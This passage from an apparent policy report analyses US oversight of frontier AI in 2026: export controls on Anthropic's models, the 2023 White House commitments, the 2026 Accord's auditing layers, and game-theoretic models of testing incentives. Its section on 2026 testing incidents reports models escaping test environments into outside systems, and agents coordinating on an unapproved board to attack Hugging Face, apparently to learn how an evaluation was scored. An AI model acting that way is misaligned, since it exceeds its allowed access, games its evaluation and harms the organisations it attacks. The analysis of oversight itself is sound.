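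Kessler's answer is the clearest evidence that early access is not entirely voluntary. The order does not punish a developer for refusing, but Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said such a developer may have to apply for a licence instead.

### How export controls can apply to an AI model

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls exports through public rules that apply to every company. It can also notify a single company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of export needs a licence.

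The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive*. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

The letter covered several ways of transferring the models, which Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists:

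- sending a model out of the United States;
- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- passing it on within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

Lawyers call a release to a foreigner inside the country a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export even though nothing crosses a border. The usual reason is that people can take technical knowledge home. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence for a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office to use Mythos 5 on 13 June.

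This rule made the ban much harder to obey. Anthropic could have tried to block connections from abroad, but a connection from Chicago does not show whether the user is American. The company also had to stop some of its employees from using the models they worked on.

Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any such transfer, according to a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg and described in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Applying for a licence might be practical for a company that sells machines to a few factories, but not for one whose product, by its own account, had gone to hundreds of millions of people.

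### Was the ban lawful?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

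The government had some grounds to worry about those services. Mayer Brown's lawyers, otherwise doubtful about the letter, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding a factual basis. A foreign intelligence service would want a model that could write working attacks on a common browser.

It is less clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Because Anthropic's models are closed, a foreign customer receives only answers, not the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

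Mayer Brown also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would let the bureau regulate remote access. The firm argued that the bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had this power. This is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

The government's best answer is that a powerful model differs from ordinary online software. Reddie explained that if access to a model is like access to controlled technical knowledge, then giving a foreigner access could be a deemed export even though the model never leaves its server. A model that writes attack code for a foreign user also gives that user something valuable to take away. Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau might have been trying to control these dangerous outputs rather than claim power over AI models in general.

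However, the export rules define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick's letter did not identify that item, so Anthropic had to guess. He might have been able to name software for cyberattacks.

The worldwide scope is the hardest part of the ban to defend. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, so it does not easily justify a ban that covers a hospital in Canada or an Anthropic engineer from France. The 2018 act may allow broader controls on emerging technologies, but it requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies such a technology.

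Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed that procedure and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. In the letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard. Kessler later said that there had been no review by other agencies and that "is informed" letters did not require one.

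His answer may be right for a letter based on the military intelligence regulation. But the ban went beyond the countries named in that regulation, so the department needed the 2018 act, which has its own procedure. Neither power alone seems to justify both the ban's worldwide reach and the speed with which Lutnick imposed it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government to have the ban cancelled. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its legal powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, which may have left the court with little to decide. If so, the government could use the same powers again before any judge rules on them.

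A public rule would have been more orderly than a letter. Mayer Brown noted that the bureau could publish a control for models that pass certain technical thresholds, using its temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know the rule in advance, and officials would have to explain what made a model dangerous. A public rule would take longer to write, so the government might still want a fast procedure for emergencies. But even then, officials should at least tell the company what the evidence is, which Anthropic says Lutnick did not do in his letter.

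Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, similarly complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* predicted that such interventions would become more common as models grew more powerful. It suggested that a government willing to block a model because of its hacking abilities might also forbid a company from fully automating AI research. Export law would be poorly suited to that, because a company staffed only by Americans could automate its research without exporting anything.

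### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with another department, the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk in early 2026 (in February, according to Just Security). The designation came during their dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

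The designation threatened Anthropic's business with every defence contractor, whereas the June ban stopped the use of two models. The threat gave the government leverage, even though the designation had nothing to do with whether Anthropic's models were safe to release. A developer that depends on military contracts might therefore agree to government testing or a limited release even if no law requires it.

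The earlier dispute also made the June ban look suspicious to some observers. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic. Spencer Fane observed that Lutnick addressed the letter lifting the controls to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, whom the administration had criticised.

The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although it had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic does not explain everything. But it made a request to OpenAI before general release and gave Anthropic an order with criminal penalties after release. The timing explains some of that difference, since officials who believe a dangerous model is already in public use have less time to negotiate, but it does not explain why they gave Anthropic so little information.

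According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic's legal challenge to the designation was still going on in July 2026, after the Commerce Department had withdrawn its export controls.

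## The public pledges of 2023 and 2026

The Commerce Department used its authority under export law to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, but no law requires AI companies to keep the promises they have made at the White House. Seven companies promised Biden in July 2023 to test and protect their models, and nine more joined later. Six signed the Accord with Trump on 29 September 2026, and neither pledge includes a penalty for breaking it.

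### What can give a pledge force

Suppose a developer releases a powerful model without outside testing. If a law required the testing, the government could take the developer to court. If the developer had a testing agreement with CAISI, it would have let down an office that was expecting the model. If it had only made a public pledge, anyone could accuse it of breaking its word, but nobody could demand anything from it.

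That accusation can hurt a company, because a bank choosing between two AI suppliers may avoid the one that misled people about safety, and skilled employees may leave. But customers and employees have to find out first, so a pledge's effect depends heavily on what companies publish.

Consumer-protection law may also help hold developers to their pledges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices and has used it against companies that broke their own privacy promises. A developer could face a similar case if it falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its safety controls. A case over a promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to win, because people can reasonably disagree about what that word requires.

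A pledge can also become law later. Biden's officials wanted this from the start and called the 2023 pledges a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Three months after the first companies signed, Biden's executive order required some developers to report the results of their red-team tests.

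### What companies promised in 2023

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) contains eight commitments. The first was to red-team major new models, partly with independent experts, paying particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.

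The companies also promised to share information about dangers with each other and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would publish a report on each major new model, including its safety evaluations. The remaining commitments concerned labels for AI-made sound and images, research on social harms, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

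Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without having promised to test it. In September the White House changed the scope for new signatories to models more powerful than each company's own best model. Most of these companies were not competing at the frontier, so the July wording would rarely have applied to them.

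The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. Wang and colleagues point out that Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments. The Accord does not mention them.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, which required 480 judgements. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest.

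The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The indicators closest to safety testing show a wide range:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | 16 |
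| Red-team with outside experts | 8 |
| Red-team internally | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Cover all the listed risks in red-teaming | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps market them, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 testing agreements. Those agreements seem to have done more than the pledge to increase information sharing.

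Companies also scored badly on protecting model weights. The study gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another because its scores for Palantir are inconsistent. At least ten companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published about themselves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company might protect its model weights well but not say how, since the details would help a thief. Silence about red-teaming is harder to justify, because a company can say that it tested a model for biological risks without revealing the questions.

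In other respects the scoring was generous. Eight companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet they received full marks for labelling such content. Without those points, the average would be about 50 percent. The researchers also gave credit for positive steps even if a company's other actions worked against the promise.

The study also can't show whether the pledge changed the companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, but the researchers suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, might have red-teamed their models without a pledge.

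Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suit each company's role in the industry, and allow the public to check them. They suggested, for example, that companies publish a progress report six months after signing.

### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2023 the main worry was what people might do with a model. By September 2026, models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests run by the models' developers.

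Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models exceeded the limits set for them.

The most serious known case was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

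On the day companies signed the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If so, OpenAI's problem was partly that senior people did not act on what their staff told them, which a better test would not have fixed.

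### The Accord's four layers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the Accord and circulated the draft. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. The companies therefore had a large part in writing their own obligations, and they did it quickly. In 2023 the White House had consulted 20 foreign governments about that year's commitments.

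The Accord is one page long. The blogger thezvi, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, reproduces its text, under which each developer of frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
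2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and deals with any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

If an agent reaches the open internet during a test, the controls should detect and stop it. If they fail, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should check that the fix works. The board committee should then hear about the failure, even if the managers responsible would prefer to keep it quiet.

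thezvi expects the companies to comply because the steps are so basic that none of them would want to admit to skipping one. But he also notes that OpenAI already had a board committee of this kind before the Hugging Face attack. In his view, either the committee did not receive the information it needed or it failed to act. A company can therefore have the fourth layer on paper and get little protection from it.

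The table compares the two pledges as the companies signed them.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven in July 2023, eight in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Internal testing | Red-teaming for misuse, social harms and national security risks | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| External testing | Independent experts help red-team major new models | Outsiders assess the company's controls |
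| Auditors | None | An external auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Board oversight | None | An independent board committee |
| Information sharing | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings of the signatories |
| Publication | A report on each major new model, including safety evaluations | None |
| Dates | Immediate start, lasting until regulation replaces them | None at signing |
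| Enforcement | None | None |

The Accord is better suited than the 2023 text to the incidents of 2026. Its controls apply during training, so they can catch a misbehaving model long before release, and it makes particular people responsible for noticing the misbehavior. The 2023 text covered some dangers of uncontrolled models, such as self-replication, but it did not make anyone inside a company responsible for checking that the safeguards worked.

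The 2023 signatories promised the public much more information than the Accord calls for. A company could carry out all four of the Accord's steps and publish nothing, which would make it almost impossible to repeat the study by Wang and colleagues. The Accord also omits bias and radiological weapons, and it doesn't commit companies to having outsiders test each major new model. Neither pledge requires a company to give the government a model before release.

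thezvi considers the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards the most important part of the Accord. Competitors that agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, and he thinks the White House's endorsement works almost like a waiver. The endorsement probably makes a federal case less likely, but it gives less protection against private lawsuits. Crowell & Moring reported in October that plaintiffs had already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

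### Who signed and who did not

Five of the six signatories had also made the 2023 commitments. The newcomer was Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to thezvi, the signatures of xAI, Meta and Nvidia were notable because all three had opposed a separate standards group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch but did not sign. Neither did the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. It is unclear whether they refused or nobody asked them.

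Microsoft and Amazon are the most significant companies missing from the Accord, because both had made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, so the government may still see its models early. Meta signed the Accord but has no known testing agreement. A pledge to hire an auditor does not replace having government scientists test a model for weapons knowledge.

### "Morally binding"

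A reporter asked Trump whether the Accord was binding in any way. He replied, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." He also compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu.

The signatories were more cautious. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord a start, and its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Senate Republican leader John Thune said Congress would eventually have to legislate on AI safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. By late October, Congress was considering a bill with many of the same elements.

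The wording also affects what the FTC could do. The Accord says the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers, which is an opinion and hard to call deceptive. Its last sentence is firmer, describing the companies as committed to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. The FTC would have to base its case mainly on that sentence and on what the companies later told their customers.

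### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal work on AI. His vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

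Before it reports in early February 2027, the Force is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure. Officials also have to work out what role the federal government should play.

The choice of leaders gives intelligence and defence officials a strong voice. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, although its testing office knows the developers best. Ferguson's membership is also awkward because he chairs the FTC, which could investigate a company for breaking the Accord. In such a case, he would know exactly what the company had promised, but he might not want to publicize the failure of a pledge he had helped put into practice.

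On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists the dates from a White House statement.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.

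By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls;
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates improve on the September text because outsiders can check some of them. On 1 January, for example, a reporter can ask Nvidia to name its auditor. The companies committed less firmly to the board meeting, which they "will aim to" hold, according to the statement quoted by CNA (2026).

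The order of the deadlines is less sensible. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The board committees may meet before the auditors have found anything, and the audits have no completion deadline. The Force's report is due within days of the second deadline, so it will probably describe what companies have set up, with very little about whether it works.

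### What "independent external auditor" leaves open

The Accord allows a company to use either an auditor or an evaluator. An evaluator tests a model, for example by trying to make an agent escape from a closed network, while an auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures. A developer could arguably satisfy the Accord by hiring a firm to read its policies and interview its managers without running the model.

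The December statement adds to the confusion. Under the Accord, the outsider assesses whether the company's controls work, but in the statement the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous supervision.

Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a legal analysis, notes that the accord sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test and does not specify who will conduct the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could both announce clean audits after very different examinations, and customers would have no way to tell which audit was more rigorous.

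Evaluators' independence also depends on their funding. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay them. Only a handful of groups specialize in this work, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and most are nonprofits. An evaluator that depended on one developer for most of its income might hesitate to write a damaging report.

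An audit can still be reliable when the audited company pays for it. Publicly traded companies pay their own financial auditors, who follow published standards, answer to a regulator and sign an opinion that investors can read. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, knows this system well. The Accord has no equivalent protections, although Crowell & Moring noted that California has passed laws to create a validation process for AI auditors.

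Access is just as important. To understand an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an outsider needs records of what the agents did and employees who feel free to answer questions. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Whichever account is right, an auditor's contract should specify what staff may tell the auditor, because cautious employees will otherwise say very little.

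The Accord also sets no deadline for fixing the problems an auditor finds. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes them. If an auditor concluded in February 2027 that a developer's controls did not work, the Accord would not stop the developer from releasing its next model that week, or require it to tell CAISI or its customers about the findings.

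## How testing policy changes a developer's incentives

A developer deciding whether to let the government test a model can predict most of the drawbacks, but the main benefit is harder to judge because it depends on what officials might do if the developer refused.

### What a developer risks and gains

The most obvious drawback for a developer is delay, since rivals keep selling while it holds back a finished model. A developer also has to expose trade secrets. In the June order, the government promises to protect them, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the details were still open to negotiation and advised companies to study them before taking part. A foreign developer would be giving its model to an American intelligence agency, and its own government might object.

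Tests can also produce findings that the developer has to act on. If testers report that a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus and the company releases it unchanged, the report could be damaging evidence in a later lawsuit. A company that never asked for the test has no such report, but it may look careless if its competitors did ask. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary testing to become a standard of care if enough companies take part, in which case not knowing about a danger would be a poor defence.

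In return, the developer gets free help from specialists. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The developer also benefits from early warning of flaws, which usually cost less to fix before customers depend on the product.

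Good relations with federal customers matter much more to some developers than to others. Anthropic told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, called its relationships with government agencies critical to its business. A request from Washington therefore puts more commercial pressure on xAI than on Anthropic.

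Testing may also make a company more credible, but not by much. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware, May 2026) reported that every major American frontier lab was taking part. Customers therefore can't use participation to tell those labs apart, although they might notice if one withdrew.

### A model of the decision

A developer may also submit a model to make a later government suspension less likely. The following model is an illustration, not an estimate of any company's real costs. It measures everything in days of revenue from the AI model in question:

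- *D* is the number of days by which testing delays the release.
- *p* is the chance that the government suspends the model if the developer does not submit it.
- *q* is the chance of a suspension if the developer does submit it.
- *L* is the length of a suspension in days.
- *R* is the lasting damage from a suspension, such as customers who never return.

A developer that skips testing expects to lose *p* × (*L* + *R*). One that submits expects to lose *D* + *q* × (*L* + *R*). Submitting therefore pays if:

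D < (p − q) × (L + R)

Anthropic's suspension in June 2026 lasted 18 days, from the Commerce Department's letter to the withdrawal of the controls. Suppose testing delays a release by 30 days and lowers the chance of a similar suspension by 30 percentage points. Submitting is then worthwhile only if *L* + *R* exceeds 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100 days. With *L* at 18 days, *R* must exceed 82 days. If testing delays the release by only five days, the threshold falls to about 17 days, so submitting is worthwhile even if *R* is zero.

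| Delay (D) | Reduction in the chance of suspension (p − q) | Lasting damage needed for submission to pay (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3 | More than 82 days |
| 30 days | 0.6 | More than 32 days |
| 5 days | 0.3 | None |
| 5 days | 0.1 | More than 32 days |

Lasting damage worth 82 days of Anthropic's revenue would be about $15 billion. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. The $15 billion figure overstates the loss, because the ban covered only two of the company's models.

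The evidence on *R* is mixed. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar restrictions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm". During the ban, the forecaster FutureSearch estimated that the chance of Anthropic going public before 21 May 2027 had fallen from about 88 percent to 78 percent. But Anthropic had filed its prospectus by early October, and its revenue grew 45 percent in the quarter after the ban. Growth had been faster before, but thezvi attributed the slowdown mainly to how Anthropic's models compared with competitors'. Lasting damage of 82 days therefore seems unlikely in Anthropic's case, though a smaller company with less loyal customers might suffer more.

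### Why the timing of a review matters more than its length

*D* is the delay that testing adds, which can be much shorter than the review. Suppose a developer needs 40 days for its own tests and gives the government access after 15. A 30-day review would then end on day 45 and delay the release by five days. If the review began only after the developer had finished, it would delay the release by 30 days. Even a ten-day review at that point would add twice as much delay as the overlapping 30-day review.

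David Sacks made a similar argument for the June order. CyberScoop reported that he called the cut in government access from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases. In the example above, a 90-day review would have delayed the release by 65 days. A 30-day review avoids delay only if officials start early enough, but at the August briefing they asked for versions as close to release as possible. Sharing an early version is less of a burden for the developer, but the results may no longer apply once the developer has changed the model.

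A developer's incentive to submit a model for testing also depends on the difference between *p* and *q*. If the government suspends tested and untested models equally often, developers have no reason to submit theirs, however frequent suspensions are. In June 2026, the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI even though both companies had cooperated with officials before release, so *q* is clearly above zero. Testing could even raise the risk of suspension if it revealed a danger that officials would otherwise have missed.

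Cooperation may still make an intervention milder, since OpenAI kept some customers while Anthropic at first kept none. But Anthropic had also cooperated, and two cases are too few to show that cooperation caused the difference.

### When rivals skip testing

The simple model leaves out competitors. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

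The same problem can affect testing. Suppose *R* is 32 days, so submitting a model saves a company 0.3 × (18 + 32) = 15 days of revenue. If its rival releases immediately, a 30-day delay costs the company 30 days of revenue, so it should skip testing. If both companies wait, customers have no better alternative and buy later, so the delay might cost only ten days of revenue. Each company should then submit, unless it could gain more than five days of revenue by releasing first and taking the other's customers.

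Two companies can therefore both skip testing even though each would be better off if both tested. A common rule solves this by removing the chance to get ahead by skipping tests. The six companies that signed the Accord have now accepted the same dates for hiring auditors, as Stan reported, so none has to go first. Those dates are still voluntary, however, and hiring an auditor delays a release much less than waiting for test results.

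A credible threat of suspension can lead companies to submit their models for testing without an agreement between them. If the government made a suspension 70 percentage points more likely for untested models than for tested ones, submitting would save a company an average of 35 days. That exceeds the 30 days lost by submitting, so a company would submit even if its rival did not. But the threat has to single out companies that skip testing, and they must believe that officials can identify a dangerous model. *Both eyes open* (2023) models companies that develop AI safely only if they see that regulators have invested in high-quality vetting. On that reasoning, a well-funded CAISI would influence developers even before it tested their models.

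### What theories of AI races assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical account of this problem. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

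If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each compares two effects of cutting safety slightly. It becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

Here *n* is the number of teams, *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and *e* measures how much each team dislikes losing. The value of *e* ranges from 0, if a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent.

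The formula suggests that testing is most likely to be cut when many similar companies compete and each cares a lot about coming first. But it depends on the strong assumptions that the race happens only once, that it has one winner, and that safety work always slows a developer down. In practice, frontier developers release new models every few months, and several can make money at the same time.

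*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes a weaker assumption about speed, that safety work adds less to it than other spending would. Government testing may fit that assumption, since a test that finds a serious flaw can save the developer time later. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that unsafe companies move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but that they alone bear the risk of a setback. That fits a faulty product better than a stolen AI model that criminals use against hospitals.

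Armstrong and colleagues found that disasters became more likely when teams knew how skilled they and their rivals were. With two teams and the values above, the risk rises from 50 percent to 67 percent if everyone's skill is public, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to what their opponents had done before. These findings suggest that published rankings could tempt both a narrow leader and a company that has fallen behind to cut safety, although people playing a game have far less at stake than an AI company.

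Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about information in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two companies that watch each other and adjust their speed as they go. The companies race when the danger is low, but if it is high enough, each may hold back because a disaster would end its own profits too. Holding back becomes harder when companies can hide their newest models, because one can build a lead before the other notices.

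The results differ largely because the companies can do different things with the information. In the 2013 model they set their safety level once, whereas in the later one they can reward or punish a rival's behaviour. The later model is closer to today's industry. It also suggests that under classified testing, a company's restraint cannot reassure rivals if they never learn that it submitted its AI model.

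But more transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that quick detection can tempt each company to wait for its rival to stop first. Similarly, a company might promise to submit its next model for testing only after seeing a competitor do so.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared one company's restraint with a rule for everyone. In the main scenario, three labs race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on the computing power they spend on making models more capable cuts that chance to 6 percent. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the chance falls only to 57 percent. One lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common limit does.

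These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts of a real catastrophe. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and also reported results for 25 percent. The rule also limits the speed of research, which a testing requirement would do only indirectly. When Gan instead raised the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs also put more into capability research, and the risk fell only to about 54 percent. Mandatory testing might have a similar weakness if developers responded to safer releases by developing models faster.

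Stricter rules can also do more harm than good. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing every unsafe developer can hold back beneficial innovation in some short development races. This supports limiting the strictest tests to models that could do serious harm.

### Policies that may not last

A company pays for some of its testing long before it releases a particular model. It may need secure computers, staff with security clearances and a way to share test results. Suppose this costs $12 million and saves $4 million a year by reducing delays, so the investment takes three years to pay for itself. A company that completes the work in January 2027 can count on only two years of savings before a new president takes office and can revoke Trump's order. If the new president revokes it immediately, the company loses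 $4 million.

Companies therefore have a reason to favour work they can use under any policy, such as better internal tests, over systems built for one federal programme. Biden's reporting duty, for example, ended before quarterly reporting began. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, complained that the Trump administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to CyberScoop. But CAISI's agreements survived the change of president, so the experience that OpenAI and Anthropic had gained with government testers remained useful.

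Uncertainty about a policy's details can discourage investment even while the policy is in force. In August, for example, the White House did not disclose its framework's metrics or starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Without those details, a developer cannot sensibly decide how many testers to hire.

When intervention is unpredictable, a company that fears a sudden ban has good reason to consult officials before a release. It can learn of objections while there is still time to respond, and it can give its own account early. aicentral reported in *Investor and Informant* that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted the administration in the two days before Anthropic's ban. Amazon had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic but also sold competing models. If contacting officials can get a rival's product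 taken off the market, companies may start reporting flaws to the government instead of to the developer that could fix them.

The same fear can make a company less candid. It might tell officials what a model can do but avoid putting a worrying test result in writing, or share the result only after finding a fix. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supported the voluntary approach but warned against using the order to punish companies for political reasons. Warner similarly worried that officials might use testing partnerships to press companies to change their products or terms of service. Clear limits on how agencies may use test results would address both concerns and give developers less reason to hide worrying results.

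### Do customers, insurers and other laws matter more?

The government can influence developers through their commercial customers, even if developers care more about those customers, their insurers and binding laws than about federal testing policy itself. Anthropic gets more than 99 percent of its revenue from customers outside government, and a business that relies on a model every day may care more about reliability than about a secret federal test. But Anthropic's prospectus warned that official actions could damage its relationships with commercial customers, partners and investors. The June ban also gave competitors an opening. Within a day, China's Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, whose weights no government order could withdraw, and Z.ai's shares closed up 33 percent the following Monday, according to aicentral.

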